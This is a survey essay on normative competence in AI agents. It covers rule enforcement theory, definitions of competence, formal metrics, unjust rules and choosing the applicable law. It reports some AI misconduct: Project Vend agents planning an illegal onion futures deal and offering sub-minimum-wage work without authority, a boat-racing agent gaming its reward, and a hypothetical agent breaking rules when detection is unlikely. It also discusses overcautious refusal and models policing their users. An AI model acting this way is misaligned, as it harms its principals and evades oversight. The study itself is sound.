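# Normative competence in AI agents: its component capacities and how well current models perform them

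## Rules, sanctions and the four tasks of an agent that must follow them

Normative competence is the ability to work out what conduct a group permits and to act accordingly, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. They use the term for AI agents, meaning software, usually built on a large language model, that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with little supervision. An agent that buys, books, hires or negotiates for someone deals with people who already have rules, many of which are not in its instructions.

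### How a group keeps its rules in force

A norm is a group's shared standard for which conduct is acceptable, backed by the group's reactions. A sanction is any disadvantage that someone suffers because others judged their conduct to be forbidden. Some sanctions are fines, but most are less overt. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) counts silence, avoidance and exclusion among the usual ones, and notes that such signals often leave the offender to guess which rule was broken. Almost every act falls under a norm, because norms include permissions, such as the freedom to choose one's own books, as well as prohibitions, such as a ban on blasphemous ones. Some norms are silly rules, which *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) defines as rules whose observance brings nobody else a direct material benefit. A dress code is one example.

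Punishing people takes effort and can leave the punisher worse off, so it is not obvious why ordinary members of a group do it. Much of economics and political science avoids the question by assuming a state that enforces the law. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) examines whether order could hold without one. Its model has one seller and two buyers, who pay in advance and trade in every period. Occasionally the seller has a chance to save money by cheating, for example by sending poor goods. A buyer can punish the seller only by not buying in the next period.

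Some numbers show why one buyer cannot manage alone. Let the price be 100 and the cost of proper delivery 60, so that an honest sale earns the seller 40, and let the seller value next period's income at 90% of this period's. Cheating one buyer saves 60. If only that buyer stays away, the seller loses 0.9 × 40 = 36, and cheating pays. If both stay away the loss is 72, and cheating no longer pays. In general, with price P, cost c and discount factor δ (the 90% in the example), a boycott by two buyers deters the seller and a boycott by one does not whenever

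δP / (1 + δ) < c < 2δP / (1 + 2δ).

So the buyers have to punish together, which requires them to agree on what counts as cheating. At first, each has only a private view of what the contract required, which the other can't see. One may regard a late delivery as a breach while the other hardly minds. They need a shared source that classifies conduct as a breach or not, and each needs to know that the other consults it too. Hadfield and Weingast call this source a classification institution. A plainer name is authoritative body, meaning the court, regulator, board or community whose judgment settles whether conduct is allowed. It doesn't need the power to coerce. Village elders or a merchants' guild can fill this role, as could the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland, one of Hadfield and Weingast's historical cases.

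A buyer in this model joins the boycott out of self-interest, even when the other buyer was the one cheated. If one buyer fails to punish, the other infers that the common labels no longer suit that buyer and gives up on future boycotts, and the seller then cheats both of them freely. Because buyers are self-interested, the labels must also match each buyer's private view often enough to make boycotting worthwhile. In a later review, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) describe what else the body needs if people are to rely on it. Its classifications must be public, clear and stable, it must reason neutrally from general materials, and it must hear evidence and argument in unforeseen cases. Without these features, a buyer cannot predict how the body will label new conduct by the seller, or be confident that the other buyer will make the same prediction.

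This theory describes three imaginary traders. It doesn't explain how a group comes to adopt one authoritative body over another, and it doesn't guarantee justice, because the labels have to serve only those whose help in punishing is necessary. If the third buyer is a peasant among members of an elite, and the peasant's boycott makes no difference to the seller, the order can remain stable even while every wrong done to the peasant is ignored. The theory is still useful to an agent entering such a group because it turns "is this allowed?" into a checkable forecast of how a particular body would label the act and what other people would then do.

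### Why the rules cannot all go in beforehand

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on the economics of contracts to argue that writing the rules down and training them into the model cannot work. A complete contract would specify what the hired person receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody writes one, because the parties cannot think of everything, drafting takes time, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to fill it when they know more. Even a contract that looks finished usually has gaps. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has no clause for a hurricane that destroys the crop.

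The instructions people give to machines have the same defect. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, the designer supplies a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. OpenAI once rewarded such a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race. That mistake was easy to fix, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers will keep making others like it, because a reward function can no more cover every circumstance than a contract can.

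People can work under incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps with implied terms. Suppose a removal firm pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or at least feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes would take the direct path and knock the vase over.

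Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a designer could not add the laws and customs to the reward, because these are incomplete too. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, the worker should probably let the vase break. If the patients hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will anger the gods, the answer may change again. New kinds of conduct create further gaps. In *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* (Patel, 2025), Hadfield imagined a community that condemns idleness and has a bow-maker who stops making bows to supervise apprentices. No existing rule settles whether the bow-maker is now idle, so someone with authority has to decide. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, applies the point to written constitutions for AI models. A document needs general phrases such as "due process" if it is to last, and those phrases need an institution that resolves disputes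 about them. Anthropic concedes part of this in the constitution for its Claude models, writing that clear rules "fail to anticipate every situation" (quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, 2026).

A fair objection is that the 2018 argument concerned systems that knew only their reward, whereas a language model has read a great deal about vases and would very likely walk around one. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models on the ground that no one can define the right reward for every pairing of input and output. That is true, but it shows only that any specified reward will have gaps. Such a reward can still be useful, and what a model learned in training probably covers most ordinary cases. The difficult cases involve rules newer than the training data, rules specific to one firm or town, and situations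 that no rule-maker had in mind. Wynn and colleagues add that groups can form and change norms within a single run of interactions, which is too fast for retraining. In all these cases, the agent has to work out what is expected on the spot.

### A purchasing agent and its four tasks

Buying is a good example of this because companies already delegate it to AI agents. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents that negotiate contracts with suppliers. According to *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026), companies can now give an agent a budget and a set of rules and let it choose their software.

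Suppose a retailer with shops in two countries has an AI agent choose its suppliers. The agent is told to find the best makers of children's nightwear on price, quality and punctual delivery, and to stay within the budget. A manufacturer in the second country makes a good offer and says it will include 500 free garments if the order arrives by Friday. The agent's instructions don't mention free garments. The agent has four tasks to complete before it replies.

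1. Identify the rule system in force. The retailer has a purchasing code, each country has its own laws on bribery and product safety, and the trade has its customs. The agent must work out which of these apply to an order that it places in one country for goods on sale in both.

2. Read the rules of that system. Say the purchasing code forbids buyers to accept "gifts" from suppliers. Free garments that go to the company, and not into anyone's pocket, might be a gift or might be a discount under another name. Other rules have no text at all. Perhaps manufacturers in the second country ignore any enquiry that fails to name a responsible manager, in which case all the agent observes is that nobody writes back.

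3. Predict how the authoritative body would classify the act. The agent's own view of the word "gift" settles nothing. The retailer's compliance board decides what the code means and a court decides what the statute means, and the two may come out differently on the same 500 garments.

4. Act on the prediction. If the board would probably approve but might not, the agent can accept, decline, ask for a lower price in place of the garments, or put the question to a manager before Friday.

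These tasks overlap. A lawyer, for example, reads a statute partly by considering how judges would read it. But the tasks require different information. An agent needs only the text to read a code. To predict the board's decision, it also needs some knowledge of the board's past decisions. The final choice depends on how serious a mistake would be and how long it would take to get an answer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which describes a small office business run by agents built on Claude models with human help, shows how differently these tasks can turn out. An engineer asked the shopkeeping agent for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither that agent nor its supervisor, a second agent with the title of chief executive, saw a problem. They were ready to go ahead until another member of staff pointed out that the Onion Futures Act,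 an American law of 1958, bans such contracts. The supervising agent then cancelled the plan. On another occasion, the shopkeeping agent offered a colleague $10 an hour to work as a security guard, although this was below California's minimum wage and the agent had no authority to employ anyone.

These anecdotes involve models from 2025 and are too few to give an error rate, but the onion case shows where an error can occur. The agents didn't notice that a special statute governed the deal. The colleague who corrected them supplied the statute, its meaning and the verdict in one message, so the agents only had to act on it, and they did so properly. Someone who looked only at the outcome would record that the shop acted lawfully and learn nothing about how the agents handled the first three tasks.

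### Why each task needs its own test

Suppose an agent performs each of the four tasks correctly in 90% of cases, and that errors in different tasks are independent. The chance that it gets all four right is then 0.9⁴ = 0.656, or about 66%. It would make at least one mistake in roughly one case in three, despite scoring 90% on each task separately. To get all four right 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 97.4% on each task.

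An overall success rate is not enough to identify which tasks an agent does badly. An agent would also score 66% if it did three tasks perfectly but picked the wrong country's law a third of the time. That agent needs a better way of finding the applicable law, and practice in interpreting statutes would not help it. An agent can also act correctly by luck. If both countries forbid the free garments, an agent that consults the wrong country's statute will still decline them. An agent that turns down every unusual offer will decline them too, and it will commit few violations, but it will be a poor buyer.

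Errors on the four tasks are probably not independent, because one model usually performs all four, and a country whose law was scarce in its training data is likely to cause errors at every stage. If the agent succeeds at each task 90% of the time, it could complete the whole chain in anywhere from 60% of cases, if no two errors fall in the same case, to 90%, if the errors all fall in the same cases. Shared causes of error push the figure towards 90%. The agent then fails in fewer cases than it would if errors were independent, but it may get all four tasks wrong in those cases.

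The later tasks also depend on the earlier ones. An agent that has picked the wrong statute may interpret it correctly and be no better off. The rates to multiply are therefore conditional: how often the agent identifies the right system, how often it interprets the rules correctly once it has the right system, and so on for the remaining tasks. A test that gives the agent the correct statute and asks only what it means approximately measures the conditional rate of correct interpretation, provided the test cases resemble the ones the agent will meet.

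Shared errors matter most when a company relies on a second model to check the first. If an agent errs in 10% of cases and a checker independently misses one in ten of those errors, errors go undetected in 1% of cases. That rises to 10% if the checker misses every error the agent makes. The supervising agent in the office shop ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic found that it shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. It approved the shopkeeper's requests for lenient financial treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

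## What researchers mean by normative competence

An agent has to get the four tasks right, but researchers disagree about whether that is enough for normative competence. Gillian Hadfield and her co-authors treat it as the ability to read how a community reacts to conduct and adjust to those reactions, while the philosopher Seth Lazar treats it as the ability to see reasons and act on them. The two accounts usually recommend the same act, but they differ when a violation would probably go unnoticed or when the rule is a bad one.

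Philosophers of moral responsibility used the idea before AI researchers did, to decide when a wrongdoer deserves blame. R. Jay Wallace, in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), made responsibility depend on the ability to grasp moral reasons and to control one's conduct in light of them. Susan Wolf had argued in the 1980s that people whose upbringing has left them unable to tell right from wrong are not responsible for the wrongs that result. Her example is a dictator's son who grows up admiring his father's cruelty. The son lacks competence in this older sense, even if he knows exactly what his father's court punishes.

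### Reading a community's sanctions

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) defines normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the conduct that caused them, and change later conduct accordingly. Suppose manufacturers stop answering a retailer's AI purchasing agent. The agent has to recognise that the silence is a sanction rather than the result of a public holiday, work out that it began when its enquiries stopped naming a responsible manager, and name one in its next enquiry.

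This definition covers reasoning back from a sanction to the act that caused it. Elsewhere in the same essay, a competent agent also predicts, before acting, which acts a community will punish and how its norms are likely to change. An agent that learned only from its own punishments would have to break each rule once to discover it. That is tolerable for a custom about enquiries, but not for a law on the flammability of children's nightwear. The essay lists five capabilities that cover both kinds of reasoning, and most of them serve more than one of the four tasks.

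| Capability | What the agent does | Task it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback detection and attribution | Notices open sanctions, such as a revoked certificate, and quiet ones, such as a drop in orders, and traces them to its own earlier acts | Reading the rules, above all the unwritten ones |
| Counterfactual norm reasoning | Forecasts how others would classify or punish an act it has not yet taken, such as raising prices during a shortage | Predicting the classification |
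| Normative meta-learning | Learns what sanctioning has in common across communities, so that it needs less evidence in a new one | Identifying the rule system and reading its rules |
| Normative information seeking | Finds the body whose word settles the matter and puts the question to it | Identifying the rule system and predicting the classification |
| Principal-agent alignment | Tells its principal (the person or firm it works for) what a choice may cost or gain, and keeps a deliberate challenge to a rule apart from a mistake | Acting on the prediction |

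The five capacities do not include reading a written text for its plain meaning, although the purchasing agent will spend much of its time on codes and statutes. This omission follows from the theory behind the list, which holds that a community's norms are whatever its members and institutions actually classify and punish. On that view, a text is only evidence of the norms, and a statute is poor evidence if no court applies it and nobody minds when others break it.

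### Responding to reasons

*Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (Lazar, 2026) defines normative competence as the ability to "recognize, understand, and act on reasons". For example, a likely fine is a reason against an act, and so is harm to a customer, even if no fine will follow.

Lazar divides normative competence into two parts. Analytical competence is knowing which reasons support which acts, and practical competence is being disposed to act accordingly. Some people know what they ought to do but don't do it, and others behave well but couldn't explain why. A model can also have one competence without the other. If the shopkeeping agent in Anthropic's office could have stated California's minimum wage when asked, but still offered a guard $10 an hour during a task, which is below that minimum, it had analytical competence on that point but lacked practical competence.

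Lazar's group has mostly measured how well models analyse moral questions. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), a study from the group, asked models to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information they would want. On short cases from earlier publications, six models from 2024 and early 2025 did at least as well as ordinary people. On new cases that buried the important facts among irrelevant ones, several of the models did significantly worse than people at finding those facts. Lazar reports that such distractions no longer interfered in a later set of 1,000 cases, and thinks current models probably reason about moral questions better than the median person. That judgment is about written analysis, and Lazar describes the idea that better analysis will lead to better conduct as a bet.

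*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) makes a different distinction, between moral performance, which is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is the ability to produce them "based on morally relevant considerations". A purchasing agent that declines the 500 free garments because it declines every unusual offer may perform correctly, but its refusal is not based on any consideration about gifts.

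Joshua May, one of the paper's authors, explained to the UAB Reporter (2026) how a test could expose this. The standard dilemmas and commentary on them are in models' training data, so testers need new cases in which they can change one detail at a time. For example, lying to a spouse becomes acceptable when the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model's answer should change when the party is added but stay the same when only the day of the week changes. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence.

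That method still needs someone to decide which details matter. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, try to do with as little of that as possible. They equate competence with having a coherent policy, meaning a reliable mapping from situations to decisions, and set four conditions:

- Rewording a case does not change the decision.
- Raising the stakes step by step may reverse the decision at some point but does not make it swing back and forth.
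- Repeated runs of one case do not come out like coin tosses.
- The agent never picks an option when everyone affected prefers another one that the authorities expressly allow.

Researchers tested nine frontier models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent detects a chemical leak while under instructions to wait for legal review. No model had a coherent policy across all three jobs, and rewording alone changed the rate of a given decision by as much as 99 percentage points.

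An agent whose decision depends on phrasing is not responding to reasons, whichever reasons are the right ones, so failing this test is informative. Passing is less informative, because an agent that overcharged every confused customer, whatever the price or wording, would still meet the conditions on rewording, stakes and repetition. Libert and colleagues accept this and describe their conditions as a minimum.

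Kilov and colleagues also object to any account on which competence is mainly prediction. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, including the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so it would be bad at arithmetic despite understanding how people think about it. The analogy is persuasive for morality, if some moral answers are better than others whatever people think. It is weaker for norms, because whether the retailer's code forbids free garments, unlike the answer to an arithmetic question, depends largely on what the compliance board decides. An agent that can predict the board's decision can therefore do most of what competence requires. But boards misread their own codes, and an agent that can only predict the ruling can't show the board why it should rule differently.

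### Doing what someone in one's position does

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) doubt that people usually calculate when they follow norms. Their theory implies a definition of normative competence, though they don't state one. They model a person as something like a language model, continuing a pattern by answering the question "What does a person such as this do in a situation such as this?"

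Leibo and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is hungry, likes apples and sees an apple and a banana on the table. She eats the apple. If she remembers that a friend asked her to save it for him, she probably takes the banana. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she is even less likely to take the apple, and she will recall this rule in many other situations involving apples, whereas the friend's request mattered only once. Alice never calculates how bad it would be to break the rule. People do sometimes list their options and choose the one with the highest expected value, but the researchers treat this as another learned procedure, and rationality as a norm in the sense that people use this procedure where their community considers it appropriate.

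Sanctions still determine what counts as a norm in the theory. An earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), calls a behaviour normative when "a generically conventional pattern of sanctioning" suggests it. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent. Sanctions here include encouragement as well as penalties, which is broader than usual. So Leibo and Hadfield largely agree about what norms are made of, but disagree about what happens in the mind of someone who follows one.

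The disagreement matters to anyone building an agent, because an agent that estimates penalties has a motive to look for occasions when they are small, whereas one that continues a pattern has no such motive and will tend to behave as usual when nobody is watching. But usual conduct can be bad. In a trade where buyers routinely take gifts that their employers' codes forbid, an agent that continues the pattern would tend to take them too.

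Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, ask for an agent that understands what a norm is for and can adapt it to new cases. In their example of failure, an AI moderator follows the wording of a ban on slurs but defeats its purpose by enforcing it against members of a minority who use a slur they have reclaimed as a mark of identity.

Edelman and colleagues suggest two methods. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) develops the first, a way of learning norms. An agent starts with degrees of belief about which simple yes-or-no rules everyone else follows nearly all the time, and revises them as it watches others act. Shared behavior that nobody's own desires explain is evidence that people are following a rule. The second method is contractualist reasoning, in which the agent asks what rule the people affected would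 agree to if they could bargain over it. The moderator would have to consider whether the users it is about to ban could accept the ban as fair. This brings their view partway to Lazar's, because the agent now judges the rule as well as learning it.

### The formal version

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also state their definition mathematically. Their setting is a Markov game, a model in which several agents act repeatedly and each act affects the situation that everyone faces next. It has three ingredients:

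- A classification scheme C takes a situation and an act and returns one of two labels, say 1 for forbidden and 0 for permitted.
- A sanctioning scheme σ gives the probabilities of the different ways in which each agent responds to a violation it observes.
- A joint policy π* describes how everyone behaves, including how they punish.

The three form an equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

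An agent that knows C but not σ knows the rules but not whether anyone enforces them. If it has seen σ at work but doesn't know C, it has seen punishments without learning what they were for. A newcomer is uncertain about both, so it assigns a probability to each possible environment θ = (C, σ, π*) and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. When it plans, it considers both material gains and expected sanctions, and it may choose an act partly to learn from the reaction.

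Competence is then the gap between this newcomer and an agent that knew the environment from the start. Let V(π, θ) be the expected payoff of the newcomer's policy π in environment θ, let V*(θ) be the payoff of the fully informed agent, and let μ give the probability of meeting each environment. Taking the gap as an average, the newcomer is ε-competent if

average over μ of [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)] ≤ ε.

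In an invented example, the purchasing agent expects ten offers of free goods, each worth 10 to the retailer. There is a 30% chance that the compliance board regards such goods as forbidden gifts and will impose a penalty of 40 for each one the agent accepts. An agent that knew the board's view would accept all ten offers if they were allowed and none if they weren't, earning 0.7 × 100 = 70 on average. The newcomer has three obvious policies.

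| Policy | Average payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Decline every offer | 0 | 70 |
| Accept the first offer, then follow the board's reaction | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (10 − 40) = 61 | 9 |
| Ask the board first, at a cost of 1 in delay | 70 − 1 = 69 | 1 |

The cautious agent never breaks a rule and is by far the least competent of the three. If the board refuses to answer questions, no newcomer can get the gap below 9. Hadfield and colleagues argue more generally that competence is limited where agents can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished. They suspect that the limit is seldom severe in human communities, which have many rules to learn from and institutions that a newcomer can consult. Their hypothesis is least plausible for groups that punish by silence.

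They define normative compliance separately, as keeping to the community's classifications even where a violation would probably go unpunished. Their measure is sanction regret, the number of forbidden acts an agent commits beyond those it would commit under the equilibrium policy π*. If F(t, π) is the expected number of forbidden acts at step t under policy π, and γ is a discount factor that gives later acts less weight, then

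sanction regret = Σ γᵗ [F(t, π) − F(t, π*)].

The measure counts forbidden acts whether or not anyone notices them. It also weights them all equally, so a fraud adds as much to the total as a breach of the dress code.

### A violation that will probably go unnoticed

An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose a forbidden act brings in 100. Inspectors catch one violation in ten, and an agent they catch forfeits the 100 and loses another 400. The expected value of the act is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50, so an agent that treats sanctions only as losses will commit it. Over 20 such opportunities, it will earn 1,000 on average. If the equilibrium policy is to abstain, the agent's sanction regret is 20 before discounting, but its record would show only about two penalties.

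On the value-gap definition, this agent is perfectly competent, because a fully informed agent that cared only about payoffs would do the same. An honest agent earns 50 less at every opportunity, so it counts as less competent. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want agents to be both competent and compliant, because competence makes an agent effective and compliance makes it trustworthy, but in this case no agent can score perfectly on both. One repair would be to measure the gap against the best policy that commits no forbidden acts, which would reduce the honest agent's gap to zero.

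An equilibrium in which no person gains by departing from the usual behaviour may not hold once a different kind of agent arrives. With a gain of 100 if undetected and a loss of 400 if caught, breaking the rule has a positive expected value whenever the chance of detection is below 20%. If inspectors catch human buyers 30% of the time, the expected value for a human is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, and people abstain. If an AI agent leaves fewer traces, so that inspectors catch it only 10% of the time, its expected value under the same rule and fine is 50. Hadfield and colleagues give a similar reason for measuring compliance separately: AI systems may behave in unforeseen ways that get round existing enforcement.

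Researchers differ on whether "competence" includes compliance. Psychologists who study norms tend to treat the two together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes a single capacity to acquire, conform to and enforce norms. Lazar's practical competence also includes acting well, and an agent that defrauds a customer whenever the odds are good is ignoring a reason that applies to it. Hadfield and colleagues find the same idea in Adam Smith, whose moral person consults an imaginary impartial spectator and tries not to deserve blame, whether or not anyone would give it. However, they classify this as compliance rather than competence.

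It is better to test whether an agent knows the norms separately from whether it follows them. A skilled tax evader already knows the tax code thoroughly, so more lessons in it would not help. Similarly, an agent that breaks rules because it misreads them needs better information or reasoning, whereas one that breaks them for gain needs different aims. Testers could not tell from a single score which problem an agent has. The dispute is also partly about terminology, since Lazar separates knowing from doing under other names. It is still unclear whether training that improves an agent's knowledge of norms also improves its compliance.

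### Unjust rules

In a hypothetical town, landlords refuse to let flats to families of a certain religion and boycott anyone who does. One of these families applies for a flat managed by an AI agent. An agent that only avoids sanctions will foresee the boycott and turn the family away. Measuring compliance does not solve this problem, because if the landlords' classification is in force, letting the flat adds one to the agent's sanction regret.

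Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell could reply that the agent has picked the wrong authoritative body. Smaller groups make their own rules within limits set by a larger one, so if national law forbids religious discrimination, it overrides the landlords. They could also reply that their list of capabilities allows for deliberate disobedience. An agent may depart from a norm to contest it, provided it does so knowingly and has warned its principal of the possible consequences. These replies deal with many real cases, but they fail where the highest authority is itself unjust and the principal has no objection.

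For Lazar, competence includes noticing that a rule lacks authority, so an agent that helps enforce the landlords' custom has failed even if nobody punishes it. Lazar reports that current models are bad at telling when a rule does not merit compliance. One objection is that someone has to decide which rules are unjust, and Hadfield and colleagues hold that AI agents must not displace people's power to determine the norms of their own communities. Lazar has some sympathy with this view. Lazar's group scores models on whether an answer is well reasoned and falls within the range that a society of people with differing moral views can accept, rather than against one true morality.

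A further reason for caution is that when unjust rules are rare, most of the rules an agent rejects will be acceptable ones unless its judgment is excellent. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of every 1,000 rules an agent meets are unjust, and that it recognises nine of them but wrongly condemns 5% of the 990 acceptable ones. It will then reject about 50 acceptable rules along with the nine unjust ones. If it disobeyed every rule it rejected, about 85% of its disobedience would be mistaken.

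This argument applies to acting on the judgment alone, not to making it. If an agent tells its principal "this custom looks discriminatory and may be illegal", a person can check, and a false alarm takes a few minutes to rule out. Both sides can therefore accept that recognising a doubtful rule is part of normative competence. They disagree about what the agent may do next, especially when its principal wants the unjust rule applied.

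### Arbitrary rules

Some rules also have no evident purpose, such as a dress code or perhaps the manufacturers' refusal to answer letters that don't name a responsible manager. An agent that infers rules from sanctions treats these like any others, because breaking them still brings a sanction, such as the manufacturers' silence. Leibo and colleagues argue that norms are normally arbitrary. For example, nothing about the colour black makes it right for funerals, but a mourner who wears yellow still gives offence.

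Even when a rule has no reason behind it, other people's reliance on it can give an agent guided by reasons a reason to follow it. Edelman and colleagues point out that applause and bowing express appreciation or respect, and that in the right setting the respect consists in the gesture. Refusing to make the gesture is rude even though the choice of gesture was arbitrary.

Arbitrary or "silly" rules also help people judge whether a group still upholds its important rules. Hadfield argues in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* that members of some groups can more easily find out whether the others are still following the same rules, and so notice sooner when the rules are changing. Silly rules make this easier because people have frequent occasions to keep or break them, and a breach harms nobody directly. A visitor who sees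 that everyone still observes the dress code learns something about whether they would also punish fraud. An agent that ignored every silly rule would make this signal less reliable for everyone else.

The arbitrary case also shows why tests of moral competence don't always test normative competence. In a community that forbids trade on its day of rest, whether an agent is allowed to place an order depends on the day of the week. A model that had learned to ignore the day as morally irrelevant would get this wrong, even though May is right that a lie is no better on a Monday.

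### Whether agents should punish others

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want agents to take part in enforcement, for instance by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law. They base this on Hadfield and Weingast's model of one seller and two buyers, in which cheating becomes unprofitable only if both buyers stop buying from the seller. If one buyer is replaced by an AI agent that buys from anyone based on price and quality, the seller can cheat the remaining human at a profit. The agent removes the deterrent even though it breaks no rule and cheats nobody. If agents take over a large share of purchasing, this could happen across whole markets.

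In some communities, failing to punish a violation is itself an offence. Hadfield and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation of why people punish at all. In such communities, an agent must help punish violators to comply fully. According to Leibo and colleagues, children react against violators by the age of two or three, and by six some will give something up to punish selfishness.

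One serious objection comes from Lazar, who worries that training models to obey rules has already had the side effect of making them insist that the people they advise or act for comply too, even when the rule is absurd, unjust or illegitimate. Declining a dishonest supplier is quite different from policing one's own user, but the same training may produce both. Another objection is that many retailers may rely on the same model. A supplier loses one customer when a human buyer believes a false rumour about it, but it could lose a thousand in an afternoon if that many retailers rely on a model that treats the rumour as true.

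Hadfield and colleagues recognize that agents may punish the wrong conduct. They imagine a long-standing supplier in three situations: many people on social media have accused it of not paying its taxes, a lower court has found it guilty, or it has merely expressed political support for non-payment. They also say that agents should not press business partners to abandon a political party. To address the problem, they propose a new kind of authoritative body, a Model Specification Institution, which would convene citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries to set standards for agents, publish worked examples, and answer agents' questions as they work. A retailers' association, for instance, could set one up to keep political pressure out of the choice of suppliers.

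No such institution exists yet on the proposed scale, so for now the case for enforcement by agents supports only a limited role. A competent agent must understand punishment well enough to predict it, but it does not have to punish anyone. If an agent does punish, it is safest when it acts on a public ruling by a recognised body and follows a policy that its principal approved in advance. The court's finding against the supplier meets the first condition, although an appeal could still overturn it. The accusations on social media do not meet it, and an agent that acted on them would penalise the supplier before anyone had heard its side.

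## Finding out which rule system is in force

An agent can't read a rule or predict a ruling until it knows whose rules apply. A shop assistant rarely has to think about this, because the shop, the customer and the law are all in one place. An AI agent may take instructions in one country, run on a server in another and trade with someone in a third. It can find the applicable rules in four steps:

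1. Locate the act: where it happens and where its effects fall, who the parties are, what kind of activity it is, and when it takes place.
2. List the rule systems that claim to govern such an act, including laws, contracts, company codes and trade customs.
3. Settle which of them prevails if they conflict.
4. Check that the rule was valid on the relevant date and that people still enforce it.

### How rules are ranked

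In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that every legal system has a rule of recognition, which people use to tell valid laws from mere demands. A simple one would be "whatever Parliament enacts is law". This rule exists because judges and other officials use it, not because a statute created it. An agent can therefore check whether a law is valid by tracing its source. A safety regulation may be valid because a minister issued it under a statute, and the statute because Parliament passed it and officials accept what Parliament enacts as law.

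The same practice ranks the rules within a country. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) describes three of the main tests: a constitution overrides a statute, a law for a special situation displaces a general one, and the version in force at the time of the events normally governs. Applying these tests takes some legal judgment. For example, to decide whether a consumer act displaces the general law of sale, an agent must first work out whether the buyer is legally a consumer.

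When a dispute involves several countries, lawyers use conflict of laws, the rules that determine which court may hear it and which country's law that court should apply. A court in one country may apply another's contract law. An agent therefore needs to identify both the law, which supplies the rule, and the court, which has the authority to interpret it.

In the European Union, the Rome I Regulation lets the parties to a contract choose its law. As *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* (2026) explains, Article 4 supplies a default if they make no valid choice. For a sale of goods, the default is usually the law of the seller's country. Article 6(2) limits the choice in consumer contracts by letting consumers keep the mandatory protections of the law that would have applied without it.

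### A sale across two countries

Suppose the retailer's two countries are both in the EU, and one of its agents manages its listings on an online marketplace. A parent in the second country orders a child's nightdress on 20 February, and the retailer ships it from its home country on 3 March. Thirty months later a seam splits and the parent complains. Under the retailer's terms, the law of its home country applies. That law gives buyers two years to complain about defects, while the second country's law gives them three. The marketplace requires sellers to accept returns for 30 days. The legal details here are invented.

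The agent first notes that the seller is a business, the buyer is a consumer and the goods went to the second country. Four rule systems could apply to the sale: the home country's contract law, the second country's consumer and safety law, the marketplace's terms and the retailer's own code.

The retailer's choice of law is valid, but the parent keeps the three-year period if the retailer directs its business at the second country, as its shops there suggest. The complaint is therefore in time. The marketplace's 30 days ran out long ago, but its terms can only add to the parent's mandatory rights.

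The agent has to check safety law separately, because the retailer and the parent cannot contract out of the second country's rules on flammable nightwear. If a stricter standard took effect there on 1 March, after the order but before the shipment, the agent has to read the transitional provision. That provision might apply the new standard to goods ordered, shipped or first put on sale after that date.

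An agent can sometimes avoid ranking the rules by following the strictest one. If the nightdress meets the stricter standard, it also meets the old one. But complying with every rule can be expensive, as it would be if the retailer gave all its customers three years to complain, and sometimes it is impossible. If the marketplace demanded customer data that the second country's privacy law forbade the retailer to share, the law would prevail over the contract. The marketplace might still suspend the retailer, so the agent would have to predict how both the marketplace and the country's authorities would react.

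### Which country a model assumes

The agent in this example knows where everyone is. Users often leave out the country, and a model then has to guess it, ask or answer in general terms. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested what seven models do, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones. It used 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", each in English and Chinese. Each model answered every prompt under three conditions: no added instruction, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give a single best answer. One bilingual annotator, who could not see which model had written each answer, labelled all 2,520 answers by the country whose rules they assumed. A second annotator relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 83%.

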